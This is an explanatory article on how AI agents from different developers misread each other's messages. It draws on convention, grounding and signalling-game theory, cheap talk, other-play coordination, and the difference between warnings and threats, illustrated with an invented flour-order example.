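# Misread signals and semantic mismatch between heterogeneous AI agents

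## What it means for one AI agent to misread another

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation by operating software and exchanging messages with people and other programs. Most are now built around large language models, and much of their communication is in ordinary language. When two agents come from different developers, the receiving agent can get a message intact and still act on a meaning the sender did not intend. In such a semantic mismatch, the sender and receiver attach different meanings to the same signal, which is any message or action meant to tell the receiver something. People misunderstand one another in the same way, and linguists, philosophers and diplomats studied the problem long before AI agents existed.

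Suppose a bakery chain's purchasing agent writes to a flour supplier's sales agent, built by a different developer: "We need 40 units soon, same terms as before. If they can't be here by the 5th we will have to buy elsewhere." The purchasing agent means 40 sacks of 25 kilograms, or one tonne, on the same terms as last month's order. It mentions buying elsewhere to help the supplier plan, since the chain's stocks run out on the 5th and it would cover that one gap from a wholesaler. The supplier's order form counts in one-tonne pallets, so its agent reads the message as an order for 40 tonnes, and it takes "same terms" to mean those of the yearly contract. Its instructions also list "buy elsewhere" as a sign that a customer is leaving. It therefore treats the message as a threat to close the account, replies "Noted", and suspends the chain's credit, as its rule for departing customers requires.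 The purchasing agent takes "Noted" as acceptance and does not contact the wholesaler. Both messages arrive intact, but the agents misread them, and the chain has no flour on the 5th.

### The terms

Inside each firm, the word "unit" works by convention. People understand each other because they expect the word to be used in the same way, though another usage would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view: a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the example of greetings: some groups shake hands, some bow, and some kiss on the cheek. Under Lewis's full definition, everyone in the group follows the regularity, expects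 the others to follow it, has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and wants the last person to conform once the rest do. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have wanted the last person to follow if the rest had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In the flour case, each firm meets these conditions among its own staff and software, but no group that includes both firms does. Tyler Burge objected to Lewis in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. An agent whose records contain only one sense of "unit" is in much the same position, and has no reason to ask which sense the other side is using.

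Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but this belief becomes common ground only when it is mutual. Speakers constantly rely on common ground without saying so. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* describes presupposing something as taking it for granted as background, or at least acting as if one does. For example, "same terms as before" presupposes one earlier deal that both sides have in mind.

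Parties build common ground through grounding, the checking, asking and repairing by which they establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One party presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The parties need to believe that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes"; perfect understanding is unattainable. In one of their transcripts, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first confirms, which is enough for a book number. The same check would have caught the confusion between sacks and pallets if the supplier's agent had repeated the order as forty tonnes.

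The force of an utterance is what the speaker does with it, such as informing, requesting, promising, warning or threatening, as distinct from what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a hearer can understand word for word without knowing whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. The purchasing agent's remark about buying elsewhere is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a warning, which would state that harm will follow from some act, or a threat, which would commit the speaker to causing the harm.

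### Levels at which meaning can differ

The simplest mismatch is over what a word refers to. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent told to "set the counter", which may set a different counter from the one intended or use a different value. They add that agents built on language models may invent the missing details where a person would ask. Such mismatches can also go unnoticed in a conversation that seems to be going well. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) describes a study of roughly 13,000 expressions from recorded conversations between two people with differing maps. The speakers sometimes appeared to agree on a landmark while thinking of different ones, particularly when the maps showed different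 numbers of the same landmark. Abbaschian treats the result as suggestive only, because the annotation relied on a language model.

Agents can misread numbers in the same way when they assume different units or scales. The date 4/5 falls in April for an American system and in May for a British one, and priority 1 is the highest priority in some queues and the lowest in others. These errors are easy to overlook because a bare number looks exact, but a sender can prevent them with little effort by stating the unit or scale.

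Agents can also differ over how strong a word is, or where its threshold lies. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, imagine a policy agent that tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the first applies "high-risk" to any concern and the second only to severe ones, the system misses real dangers while both agents' records show the policy in force. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a grid-management agent reports during a power cut that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. A public-communications agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Agents can also differ over which scale a word belongs to. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, note that "prioritise urgent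 cases" can mean sorting patients by severity of symptoms or by how soon they need attention. The researchers invented all three examples, which illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of how common it is.

In a mismatch of force, the receiver understands the words and what they refer to but mistakes what the sender is doing with them, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. Clark and Brennan use a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico, taking the introduction for an instruction, asks where he should meet him. Abbaschian describes a scenario in which a ministry's software mistakes a query for a directive because official letters of both kinds look nearly identical.

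Indirectness and silence are even harder to interpret, since the receiver has to infer a meaning that nobody put into words. "You're standing on my foot" is worded as a report but is nearly always a request. "Have you eaten?" is a routine greeting in Chinese that English speakers may find intrusive. Abbaschian observes that listeners readily take silence for agreement, so a process meant to expose a misunderstanding can end up confirming it. Silence is even less informative between programs than between people, because it may mean consent, refusal, a full queue or a crashed server. A bare "Noted" is not much more informative.

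Errors at one level contribute to errors at another. The supplier's agent inferred a threat partly from a stock phrase and partly from what looked like a forty-tonne order with a deadline, because a customer placing such an order has more leverage.

### What makes agents heterogeneous

Heterogeneous agents differ in developer, model, training data, instructions or protocol (a published set of rules for the form, order and sometimes the meaning of messages). Yang and colleagues add tools, memory and update history. Each can change what a message means to an agent. Training data influence which sense of "stable" an agent considers first. Instructions set thresholds and attach consequences to phrases, as the supplier's list did. Memory determines which earlier deal "before" refers to. A tool determines the units, because the agent has to enter the number in whatever field the order form provides.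 After an update, two agents that understood each other in March may no longer do so in April, and their messages may not show the change.

A shared origin does not guarantee that two agents will interpret a signal the same way. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents can start from the same trained model and diverge through further training, different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or separate updates. Conversely, agents from different developers may belong to one organisation that configures them all. Reid and colleagues restrict their analysis to that setting, and contrast it with agents deployed by separate organisations, which may lack both a common protocol and common oversight. In the flour case, the agents belong to separate organisations, and nobody can compare their two definitions of a unit beforehand.

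Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that the problem lies in language itself. A model's internal state is a point in a very high-dimensional space, while a sentence is a short string of discrete symbols. Many different states yield the same sentence, so the mapping from state to sentence has no true inverse, and a receiver that works backwards from the sentence will almost never arrive at the sender's exact state. They say these errors accumulate over repeated exchanges.

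The premise is sound, but it applies equally to two copies of one model and to two people, so it cannot by itself explain why heterogeneous agents should do worse. By Clark and Brennan's criterion, a receiver needs only enough information to act as the sender intended, not the sender's exact state. The message "40 sacks of 25 kilograms" provides enough across almost any difference in internal representation. Zhou and colleagues also cite a more relevant empirical observation from other work, that even closely related models draw the boundaries of words in different places.

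### Misreading, noise, lying and disbelief

Several other failures can have the same results as a misreading. One is noise, which is damage to a signal or loss of part of it in transit. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication measures noise by the uncertainty that remains about the transmitted signal *X* once the receiver has the signal *Y*, written *H*(*X*|*Y*). When this quantity is zero, as it was in the flour case, the receiver can reconstruct the transmission perfectly. Shannon's theory assumes that both ends use known and fixed rules for encoding and decoding, and a misreading arises exactly where that assumption fails. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records a different fault that involved no misreading. One agent handed a task to another, but the software added the user's message to the history too late for the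 second agent to see it.

Abbaschian formally defines a misunderstanding as *d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ τ, where *M* is the meaning the speaker sought to convey, *M̂* is the meaning the listener reconstructed, and *d* measures the distance between them. The threshold τ is the point at which the listener would act, commit or conclude differently from what the speaker sought, so small differences in nuance do not count. Under this definition, a misunderstanding exists whether or not anyone notices it.

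Lying and disbelief fall outside this definition. If the purchasing agent had invented the deadline to get faster service and the supplier's agent had believed it, the supplier's agent would have understood the message as intended, even though it was false. A supplier's agent might also understand the message to mean that the chain will go to a wholesaler after the 5th, but judge this a bluff and do nothing. These problems need different remedies. Retransmission can fix noise but not a misreading, since the receiver will interpret the second copy using the same definitions. Proof of sincerity may overcome disbelief, but it can make a misreading worse. Evidence that the chain really would buy elsewhere would only have made the supplier's agent more confident in its error.

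Yang and colleagues also distinguish misreading a task from failing at it. A model that answers "an architect" when asked "Who designed this building?" has done a different task from the one requested, while a model that names the wrong architect has understood the request but answered incorrectly.

To judge what a software agent meant by a message, an investigator can look at the agent's instructions, its records, its later corrections and what it did next. Schoenegger and colleagues go further and define meaning itself by behaviour. They show two agents the same events, ask each whether a term applies, and count a contradiction whenever one says yes and the other says no.

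### Two questions for the evidence

How often heterogeneous agents misread each other is a separate question from how often those misreadings matter. In a survey of twelve languages that Abbaschian cites, people stopped to repair some problem of speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and conversation survives because they do. Language models may be worse at repair. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that models perform fewer acts of grounding than people and tend to presume common ground. Misreadings that nobody catches are also the least likely to be counted.

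In a first measurement of misreading, Yang and colleagues gave the same 6,629 questions to five open-weight models from different families and asked each model to pick the description of the requested task from a list. Error rates ranged from 1.7% for the best model to 10.7% for the worst. Part of that gap comes from the multiple-choice format, because most of the worst model's excess errors occurred when the correct description was last. When it was first or second, the highest error rate was still 3.8 times the lowest. But the models' mistakes in identifying the task had little connection with whether they answered the question correctly in a separate run, so the figures are better evidence of how often models misread a task than of how much harm misreading does.

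Pairing different agents can improve results. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models, since superseded, negotiated over how to divide scarce resources. When their goals conflicted sharply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% respectively when each negotiated with a copy of itself. When the conflict was milder, GPT-5 mini did worse with the weaker Qwen 3.5 Flash than with its own copy. Heterogeneity alone therefore does not predict failure, and a study in which two different agents fail has to show that a difference in meaning was the cause.

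The other question is whether shared protocols reduce misreading. Zhou and colleagues note that two current protocols, MCP and A2A, give messages a common structure but leave the content in ordinary language, so "unit" would be as ambiguous as before. Simple shared rules can still help. When Yang and colleagues had a model propose new wordings for 1,579 questions, errors in naming the task fell from 4.16% to 2.31%. Nearly all the changed messages kept the original question and added a line stating what kind of answer the sender wanted. Telling the sender exactly which model would receive the message barely improved the results further. These were short factual questions with one right reading, and neither side had anything at stake. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated a much harder case, in which two agents applied six colour words at random. The agents could use only the words that tests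 showed they agreed on, and in 95 of 100 runs no word passed the tests.

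## Formal models of signals whose meaning is not shared

David Lewis's 1969 book on convention contains the simplest model of how an arbitrary signal acquires a meaning. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in, say danger or safety, and lights either a red or a blue lamp. A receiver who sees only the lamp then takes shelter or carries on. Both players score a point if the act suits the state, and neither scores otherwise. *Communication and Representation* (2020) splits the play into a sender's rule, which maps states to signals, and a receiver's rule, which maps signals to acts. The payoff depends only on the two rules combined.

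Two opposite codes work equally well. Red can mean danger and blue safety, or the reverse, and players who use the same code succeed every time. Lewis called these codes signalling systems. As Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues explain in *David Lewis in the Lab*, a player who is the only one to abandon the code always does worse, so each code is stable once in use. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. If the employer knows the code, this works as well as plain English, and so does saying "my ability is low" when it is high.

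With three states and three signals there are six such codes, and with *n* of each there are *n*! (*n* factorial). If two groups each settled on a code at random, their codes would match half the time with two signals and one time in six with three. A receiver from one group paired with a sender from the other would on average choose the right act no more often than if it guessed.

Groups can settle on a shared code without agreeing on one beforehand. Bruner and colleagues put students in groups of six senders and six receivers, re-paired them at random each round, and told both players the true state afterwards. The groups quickly developed a shared code when there were two equally likely states, but were less likely to do so with three states or when one state was much more common. Simon Huttegger, one of the researchers, had earlier proved a matching result for a standard model of evolution.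 With two equally likely states, populations end up using one of the two possible codes, but when one state is more likely, some populations end up ignoring the signals. A receiver who ignores the signals and always guesses a state that occurs 90% of the time is right 90% of the time.

These results explain how one group comes to share a code, but not what happens when two groups with different codes meet. They also depend on feedback after every round, which an agent dealing with another firm's agent may never get.

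### A receiver unsure of the code

Suppose that danger is present on 30% of occasions. The receiver shares the sender's code with probability *s*, and otherwise reads it inverted. An apparent alarm can then arise in two ways: from real danger and a shared code, with probability 0.3*s*, or from safety and an inverted code, with probability 0.7(1 − *s*). By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger given an apparent alarm is

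0.3*s* / (0.3*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*)).

| Chance that the code is shared (*s*) | Chance of danger after an apparent alarm | Chance of danger after an apparent all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

A receiver that assumes a shared code assigns probability 1.0 to danger after every apparent alarm, whatever the true value of *s*. Even at *s* = 0.9, about one in five apparent alarms is false. Below *s* = 0.7, an apparent alarm accompanies safety more often than danger, and at *s* = 0.5 it carries no information. This loss of information comes from not knowing which code is in use, so the signal is as informative at *s* = 0.1 as at 0.9, provided the receiver reverses its interpretation.

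At *s* = 0.9, a second alarm leaves the probability of danger at 0.79. If the errors came instead from noise that flipped each transmission independently 10% of the time, a second alarm would raise it to 0.97. Learning the true state once is enough for the receiver to determine whether its partner's code is inverted, so a test message about something both sides can already see is more informative than any number of repetitions. A long record of signals also helps if the receiver knows how common danger is, because a partner with an inverted code will seem to raise the alarm 70% of the time instead of 30%.

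The calculation assumes that the receiver knows *s*, but nobody has a reliable figure for two real agents. It also treats every mismatch as a complete reversal, which is rare with ordinary words. Two agents that differ over "stable" will probably still agree on the clearest cases. *s* may be close to 1 for common words and much lower for a private abbreviation or a numerical scale.

### When interests diverge

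In the models so far, the players want the same outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models players who want different outcomes and communicate by cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. In the usual textbook version, the sender knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action as close to *t* as possible, while the sender would prefer *t* + *b*. In Farrell and Rabin's example, *t* is the ability of a job applicant, Sally, and *b* is the amount by which she wants her employer to overrate her.

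Sally cannot credibly report her exact ability, because if the employer believed her figure, she would add *b* to it, and if the employer subtracted something to compensate, she would add more. A coarser report can be credible because the only exaggeration available may be too large to benefit her. For example, when *b* is 0.1, she can send "low" for abilities below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The employer responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 she prefers "low", and above it "high". In general, with two messages, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2*b*. Up to seven distinct messages are possible when *b* is 0.01, but only two when it is 0.1, and from 0.25 upwards her messages convey no information about her ability.

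Crawford and Sobel proved that informative talk always takes this interval form, and that under further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The messages in this model are vague, but nobody misreads them, because both players know *b* and therefore know that "high" starts at 0.3. A receiver who wrongly supposed that Sally had no bias would put the boundary at 0.5 and respond to "high" with 0.75 instead of 0.65. Being wrong about her motives would thus cause the receiver to misinterpret her message. The standard model rules out this error by assumption, but agents from different firms seem exposed to it, since neither can normally see the other's instructions.

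### Literal meaning and credibility

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves the choice of words as open as Lewis's does, and it always permits a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores everything, so neither has a reason to change. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd between people who share a language. They think a hearer starts with a statement's usual meaning, then judges its credibility by asking whether the speaker would want it believed if it were true, and whether the speaker might want it believed even if it were false. Sally's statement "my ability is high" passes both tests if she wants the job that suits her ability, but it fails the second if she wants the better-paid job regardless.

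Joseph Farrell had turned this idea into a formal test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). Suppose a sender says something unexpected whose literal meaning is clear. The receiver should believe it if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom the statement is true. Farrell calls an equilibrium neologism-proof if no such credible statement would upset it.

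Farrell and Rabin illustrate the test with a different job. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 2 if she reveals this before the employer hires her, but 3 if the employer has to hire her as a manager who chooses the task herself. An equilibrium in which she reveals the answer exists only if the employer interprets anything she says, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the two tasks. With a shared language, she can decline to answer. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that laboratory subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and credible new statements drew senders away from an equilibrium.

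All of this rests on what Farrell and Rabin call the rich-language assumption, under which a message can fail because the receiver doesn't believe it, but never because the receiver doesn't understand it. If two agents use "unit" in different senses, they get different answers at the first step of the procedure, which is to take the message's usual meaning. Credibility checks do not catch the error, because the sender may have good reason to say either. *Fragile meaning* (2024), an experiment in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, studies a less visible problem, in which people lack common knowledge of how much of a language they share.

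### Doubt about the other side's vocabulary

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) dropped the rich-language assumption. The receiver does not know which messages a given sender is able to use. In the simplest example, the two sides have identical interests, and the value *t* again lies between 0 and 1. Every sender can stay silent. With probability *p*, a sender also has a word for high values, and otherwise it has no words. Silence may therefore mean that *t* is low or that the sender has no word to use.

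At *p* = 1/2, a sender with the word does best to use it when *t* is above 0.62. The receiver's best response to silence is then 0.43. It would have chosen 0.31 if it had known that the sender had the word, and 0.50 if it had known that the sender did not. The compromise is therefore wrong for either kind of sender, although nobody has lied and no signal has been lost.

The loss is the average squared distance between the action and *t*. It is 0.052 if the receiver knows what each sender can say, and 0.061 if it does not know but allows for the possibility that a sender lacks the word. If the receiver assumes every sender has the word, and senders that do have it make the same assumption, the loss is 0.083, the same as if the receiver ignored all messages and always chose 0.5. As in the alarm example, a receiver that allows for doubt loses some of the benefit of communication, but one that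 overlooks it can lose all of the benefit.

Blume and Board distinguish a message's indicative meaning, the set of states it points to, from its imperative meaning, the action it brings about. In Lewis's game and in Sobel and Crawford's model, each message has a single meaning of each kind. When vocabulary is private, the states that silence points to depend on the sender, and if the receiver's understanding is private too, the action a word brings about depends on the receiver. Blume and Board prove that, with common interests and every possible vocabulary having some chance of occurring, meanings vary in this way even in the best equilibrium. The published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), adds that communication can suffer badly even when both sides know that their competence is adequate, because knowing that a partner has enough words doesn't tell them which words the partner has.

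When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, the receiver's doubt about the sender's vocabulary can improve communication. When the sender's bias is 0.3, ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing and the average squared error is 0.083. Blume and Board show that a suitable spread of possible vocabularies can reduce this error to 0.070. A receiver that cannot tell deliberate silence from forced silence responds less harshly to silence, so a sender with a low value has less reason to exaggerate. The result shows only that this improvement is possible, since nobody has arranged real agents' vocabularies to have the right spread.

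The theory still assumes that both sides know how likely each vocabulary is and what strategy the other follows. Hagenbach and Koessler, in *Partial Language Competence*, relax this by letting a player know only how the other side behaves on average across the messages the player does not understand, rather than how it behaves for each one. This is closer to the situation of an agent that meets an unfamiliar phrase, but the model still assumes that the player's averages are correct, and an agent facing a new partner may have no basis for them.

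### What a costly signal can prove

When talk is not credible, a sender can make itself believed by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a state's leaders to do this. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

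If a disputed territory is worth 10 to a determined state and 2 to an indifferent one, only the determined state will accept a sunk cost of 5 to demonstrate its interest. Tied hands work through a penalty that the sender suffers only if it backs down, and Thomas Schelling's account of threats depends on the same kind of commitment. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's Knesset and found that both kinds of signal affected the members' assessments of a state's resolve.

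Resolve is a matter of degree, and cost measures it fairly directly. Content is harder to convey through cost. From the 5 units spent on mobilisation, the receiver can infer that the state cares, but not which concession would satisfy it or whether it expects to attack or be attacked. The receiver must also know what the signal cost the sender. Between software agents, a deposit that would ruin a small firm may be trivial for a large one, and the receiving agent may not know which it is dealing with. Fearon's models assume that both sides understand the issue in dispute and the costs.

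A signal's cost can convey meaning in one special case, when it is the only difference between two signals. Suppose lighting the red lamp loses 0.05 points and lighting the blue lamp loses none. If danger is present 30% of the time, using red for danger loses an average of 0.015 points a round, while using red for safety loses 0.035. Two players who had never met could each work this out and choose red for danger.

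### What designers who cannot confer should build

Other-play is a general method for finding such differences. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what learning rule independent designers should adopt if their agents must later cooperate without a chance to compare strategies. The usual rule is self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works between them, and a separately trained partner will often have settled on a different one.

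Their illustration is a game with ten levers in which two strangers each pull one and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. It always matches a copy of itself, but it matches a stranger who also picks one of the nine only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one both players can single out without an agreement, and they score 0.9 if they both pull it.

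Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*. Other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over the game's symmetries φ, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The agent trains with a partner that has broken every tie at random, so it learns not to depend on how ties are broken. Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses this rule, the other cannot do better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of rules gives a higher expected score.

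When neither lamp carries a penalty, swapping red and blue is a symmetry of the lamp game. Either code then succeeds half the time on average, while ignoring the lamps and always assuming safety succeeds 70% of the time. Under other-play, agents therefore ignore the signal. If using the red lamp loses 0.05 points, the symmetry disappears, other-play selects the code in which red means danger, and the average score rises to 0.985. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses the Cat and Dog game, where the safe course is also to give up some reward to reveal the fact instead of signalling it without a penalty.

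Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange limited hints. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same type. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised it to 17.65 alone and 22.07 with other-play. Teaching agents to reason several steps ahead about a partner's reasoning did not produce good scores with new partners.

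Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the other-play agent had also received the extra training task, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of other-play.

The method applies more narrowly than these scores may suggest. A designer has to supply the list of symmetries, and the players must have identical interests. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original proof of optimality as informal and supplies a rigorous criterion for judging the method. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents built this way fail with partners that use special conventions. A business agent trained on its own firm's records is very likely to be such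 a partner. Avoiding arbitrary conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) considers cases in which several possible referents remain interchangeable, and has the agents coordinate on whatever both are attending to.

The assumption that signals come without labels is the least realistic one for agents that communicate in words. Hu and colleagues excluded any shared associations that might make one option stand out. Two language-model agents start with an advantage over players with coloured lamps, because a message reading "alarm" is not interchangeable with one reading "all clear". But Hayler and colleagues observe that descriptions in words also create new ways to coordinate, which can compete with those in the structure of the game. Two agents may then fail to coordinate because one follows the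 words and the other follows the payoffs.

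## Warnings and threats: how they differ and how one is taken for the other

The purchasing agent meant its remark about buying elsewhere as a warning, but the supplier's agent took it as a threat. In speech-act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, a warning is an assertive, meaning that the speaker vouches for the truth of a statement and takes on no further obligation. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an essay on the ethics of ultimatums, describes a conditional threat as both a commissive and a directive. The speaker commits herself to an action, as in a promise, and tries to get the hearer to do something, as in an order.

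The essay borrows an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music is warning her. If he says he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her. Jon Hovi also defines a threat by intention, as a signal that the speaker means to hurt somebody unless that person acts as the speaker prescribes.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in terms of moves in a game. He wrote that "a warning does not constitute a move", while a threat is "the commitment to a strategy for a second move". The hearer moves first, by complying or refusing, and the threatener has already committed to a response if the hearer refuses. A speaker who gives a warning only informs the hearer of what the speaker would do anyway.

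In *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy*, Walton (2014) sets out conditions for warnings and threats. A speaker who warns has reason to think that a future event would be bad for the hearer, believes that the hearer would benefit from knowing about it, and offers a way to avoid it. In a threat, the hearer has reason to think that the speaker can cause the harm, both presume that it will not happen otherwise, and the speaker commits to causing it unless the hearer obeys. Walton treats that commitment as the essential difference. When the harm would be the speaker's own act, it is hard for an observer to tell whether the speaker has made that commitment. The bakery chain can buy elsewhere, and nobody else will make that switch for it, so under these conditions the purchasing agent's message looks much like a threat even though the agent meant it as a warning.

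### Would the speaker do it anyway?

In such cases, it helps to apply an incentive test, which is to check whether the speaker, after a refusal, would do the harm even if it had never mentioned it, or only because it had said it would. The table gives invented payoffs for the chain on the 5th, when no flour has come.

| What the chain's message was | Does what it announced | Holds back, having said nothing | Holds back, having announced it |
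|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that it will cover one gap from a wholesaler | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Threat to close the account | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Bluff about closing the account | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The chain goes to the wholesaler whether or not it has said it will, because its payoff from doing so is 5, compared with 1 or −3 otherwise. It would rather keep the account, for a payoff of 6, than close it, for a payoff of 3. But if it has said it will close the account and would lose 4 in reputation by going back on its word, keeping the account yields only 2, so it prefers to close it. If it would lose only 1, keeping the account still yields 5, so the chain keeps it whatever it has said.

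Schelling similarly required that a threatener visibly prefer not to carry out the penalty. Otherwise the hearer will expect the harm anyway and see no point in complying. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a person can make a threat while secretly hoping the hearer will resist. For example, a government that has always wanted a piece of land may threaten to annex it unless a neighbour withdraws its troops, and hope that a refusal gives it a pretext. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* defends Schelling by arguing that his condition concerns the intention the speaker communicates, so feigned reluctance is enough. That seems right, but it limits how a receiver can use the test, because the receiver can see only the displayed reluctance and not the speaker's actual payoffs.

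Nozick himself distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his 1969 essay, gives the example of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. An employer who would prefer to stay open but commits to closing in order to sway the vote is making a threat. An employer who is indifferent to closing but makes the announcement to sway the vote is also making a threat, although this case cannot be classified from the payoffs alone. An employer who would rather close, and says so only to inform the workers, is warning them.

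The disputed case is an employer who would really close and says so to sway the vote. Nozick's view of a similar example suggests that this is a warning. In that example, a teacher who wants a lazy student to work harder tells him he is going to fail, but she did not decide on the failing mark for that purpose. Critics can reply that an announcement made to influence somebody is already close to a threat. Nozick's view is still more useful for agents that do business, because nearly every commercial warning also benefits the party that gives it. If the purchasing agent had mentioned the wholesaler partly to hurry the supplier, the message would still be a warning, provided empty stockrooms were the reason for the purchase.

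### When the hearer does not recognise the threat

Nozick also held that a speaker coerces a hearer only if the hearer knows about the threat. In his example, a man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The hearer has noticed a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the words as a warning about it, and stops. The speaker gets what he wanted, but he hasn't coerced the hearer, who didn't know about the threat.

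The handout objects that this condition applies to speech acts in general. Someone who shouts "Watch out!" as a bull is about to charge fails to warn a bystander who does not hear the shout or does not take it as a warning. Similarly, a chair who declares a meeting open when nobody is listening has not opened it. J. L. Austin had already required this "uptake" in his theory of speech acts, so H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose definition of coercion Nozick was amending, would probably have found the extra condition unnecessary.

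The objection is sound, and it makes the example more relevant to other misreadings. Because the hearer stopped, neither man has any evidence that they misunderstood each other. The misunderstanding causes trouble at the next move, when the gunman may make a further demand of someone who does not know he is facing a gunman, or the hearer may walk around the rock to avoid the danger he imagines and so bring on the real one. A supplier could make the same mistake with a customer's real threat to close its account. If the supplier took the threat for a warning about low stocks, it might arrange for a wholesaler to cover the gap, consider the matter settled and lose the customer.

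### Harder cases

An automatic penalty can be a warning from one party and a threat from another. If a supplier's system adds 5% to every late payment and its sales agent mentions the charge in a reminder, the agent is giving a warning, because the charge would apply even without the reminder. But the firm introduced the charge to make customers pay on time, so it can count as a threat from the firm, just as *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* classes laws as threats in the broadest sense because states enforce them by coercion. A customer deciding how to reply can reasonably treat the reminder as a warning, because the agent cannot bargain over the charge and paying on time will not encourage it to ask for more.

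Schelling's account of deterrence helps explain why such cases are confusing. He compared a deterrent threat to parking a car in another driver's way, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. The more completely a threatener gives up its own later choice, the more its threat resembles a fact about the world. In a compellent threat, which demands that the hearer do something, the threatener has to specify what and how much, and give a believable assurance that the harm will stop if the hearer complies. A precise demand with such an assurance is therefore some evidence of a threat, although a warning about perishable stock will also contain a quantity and a date.

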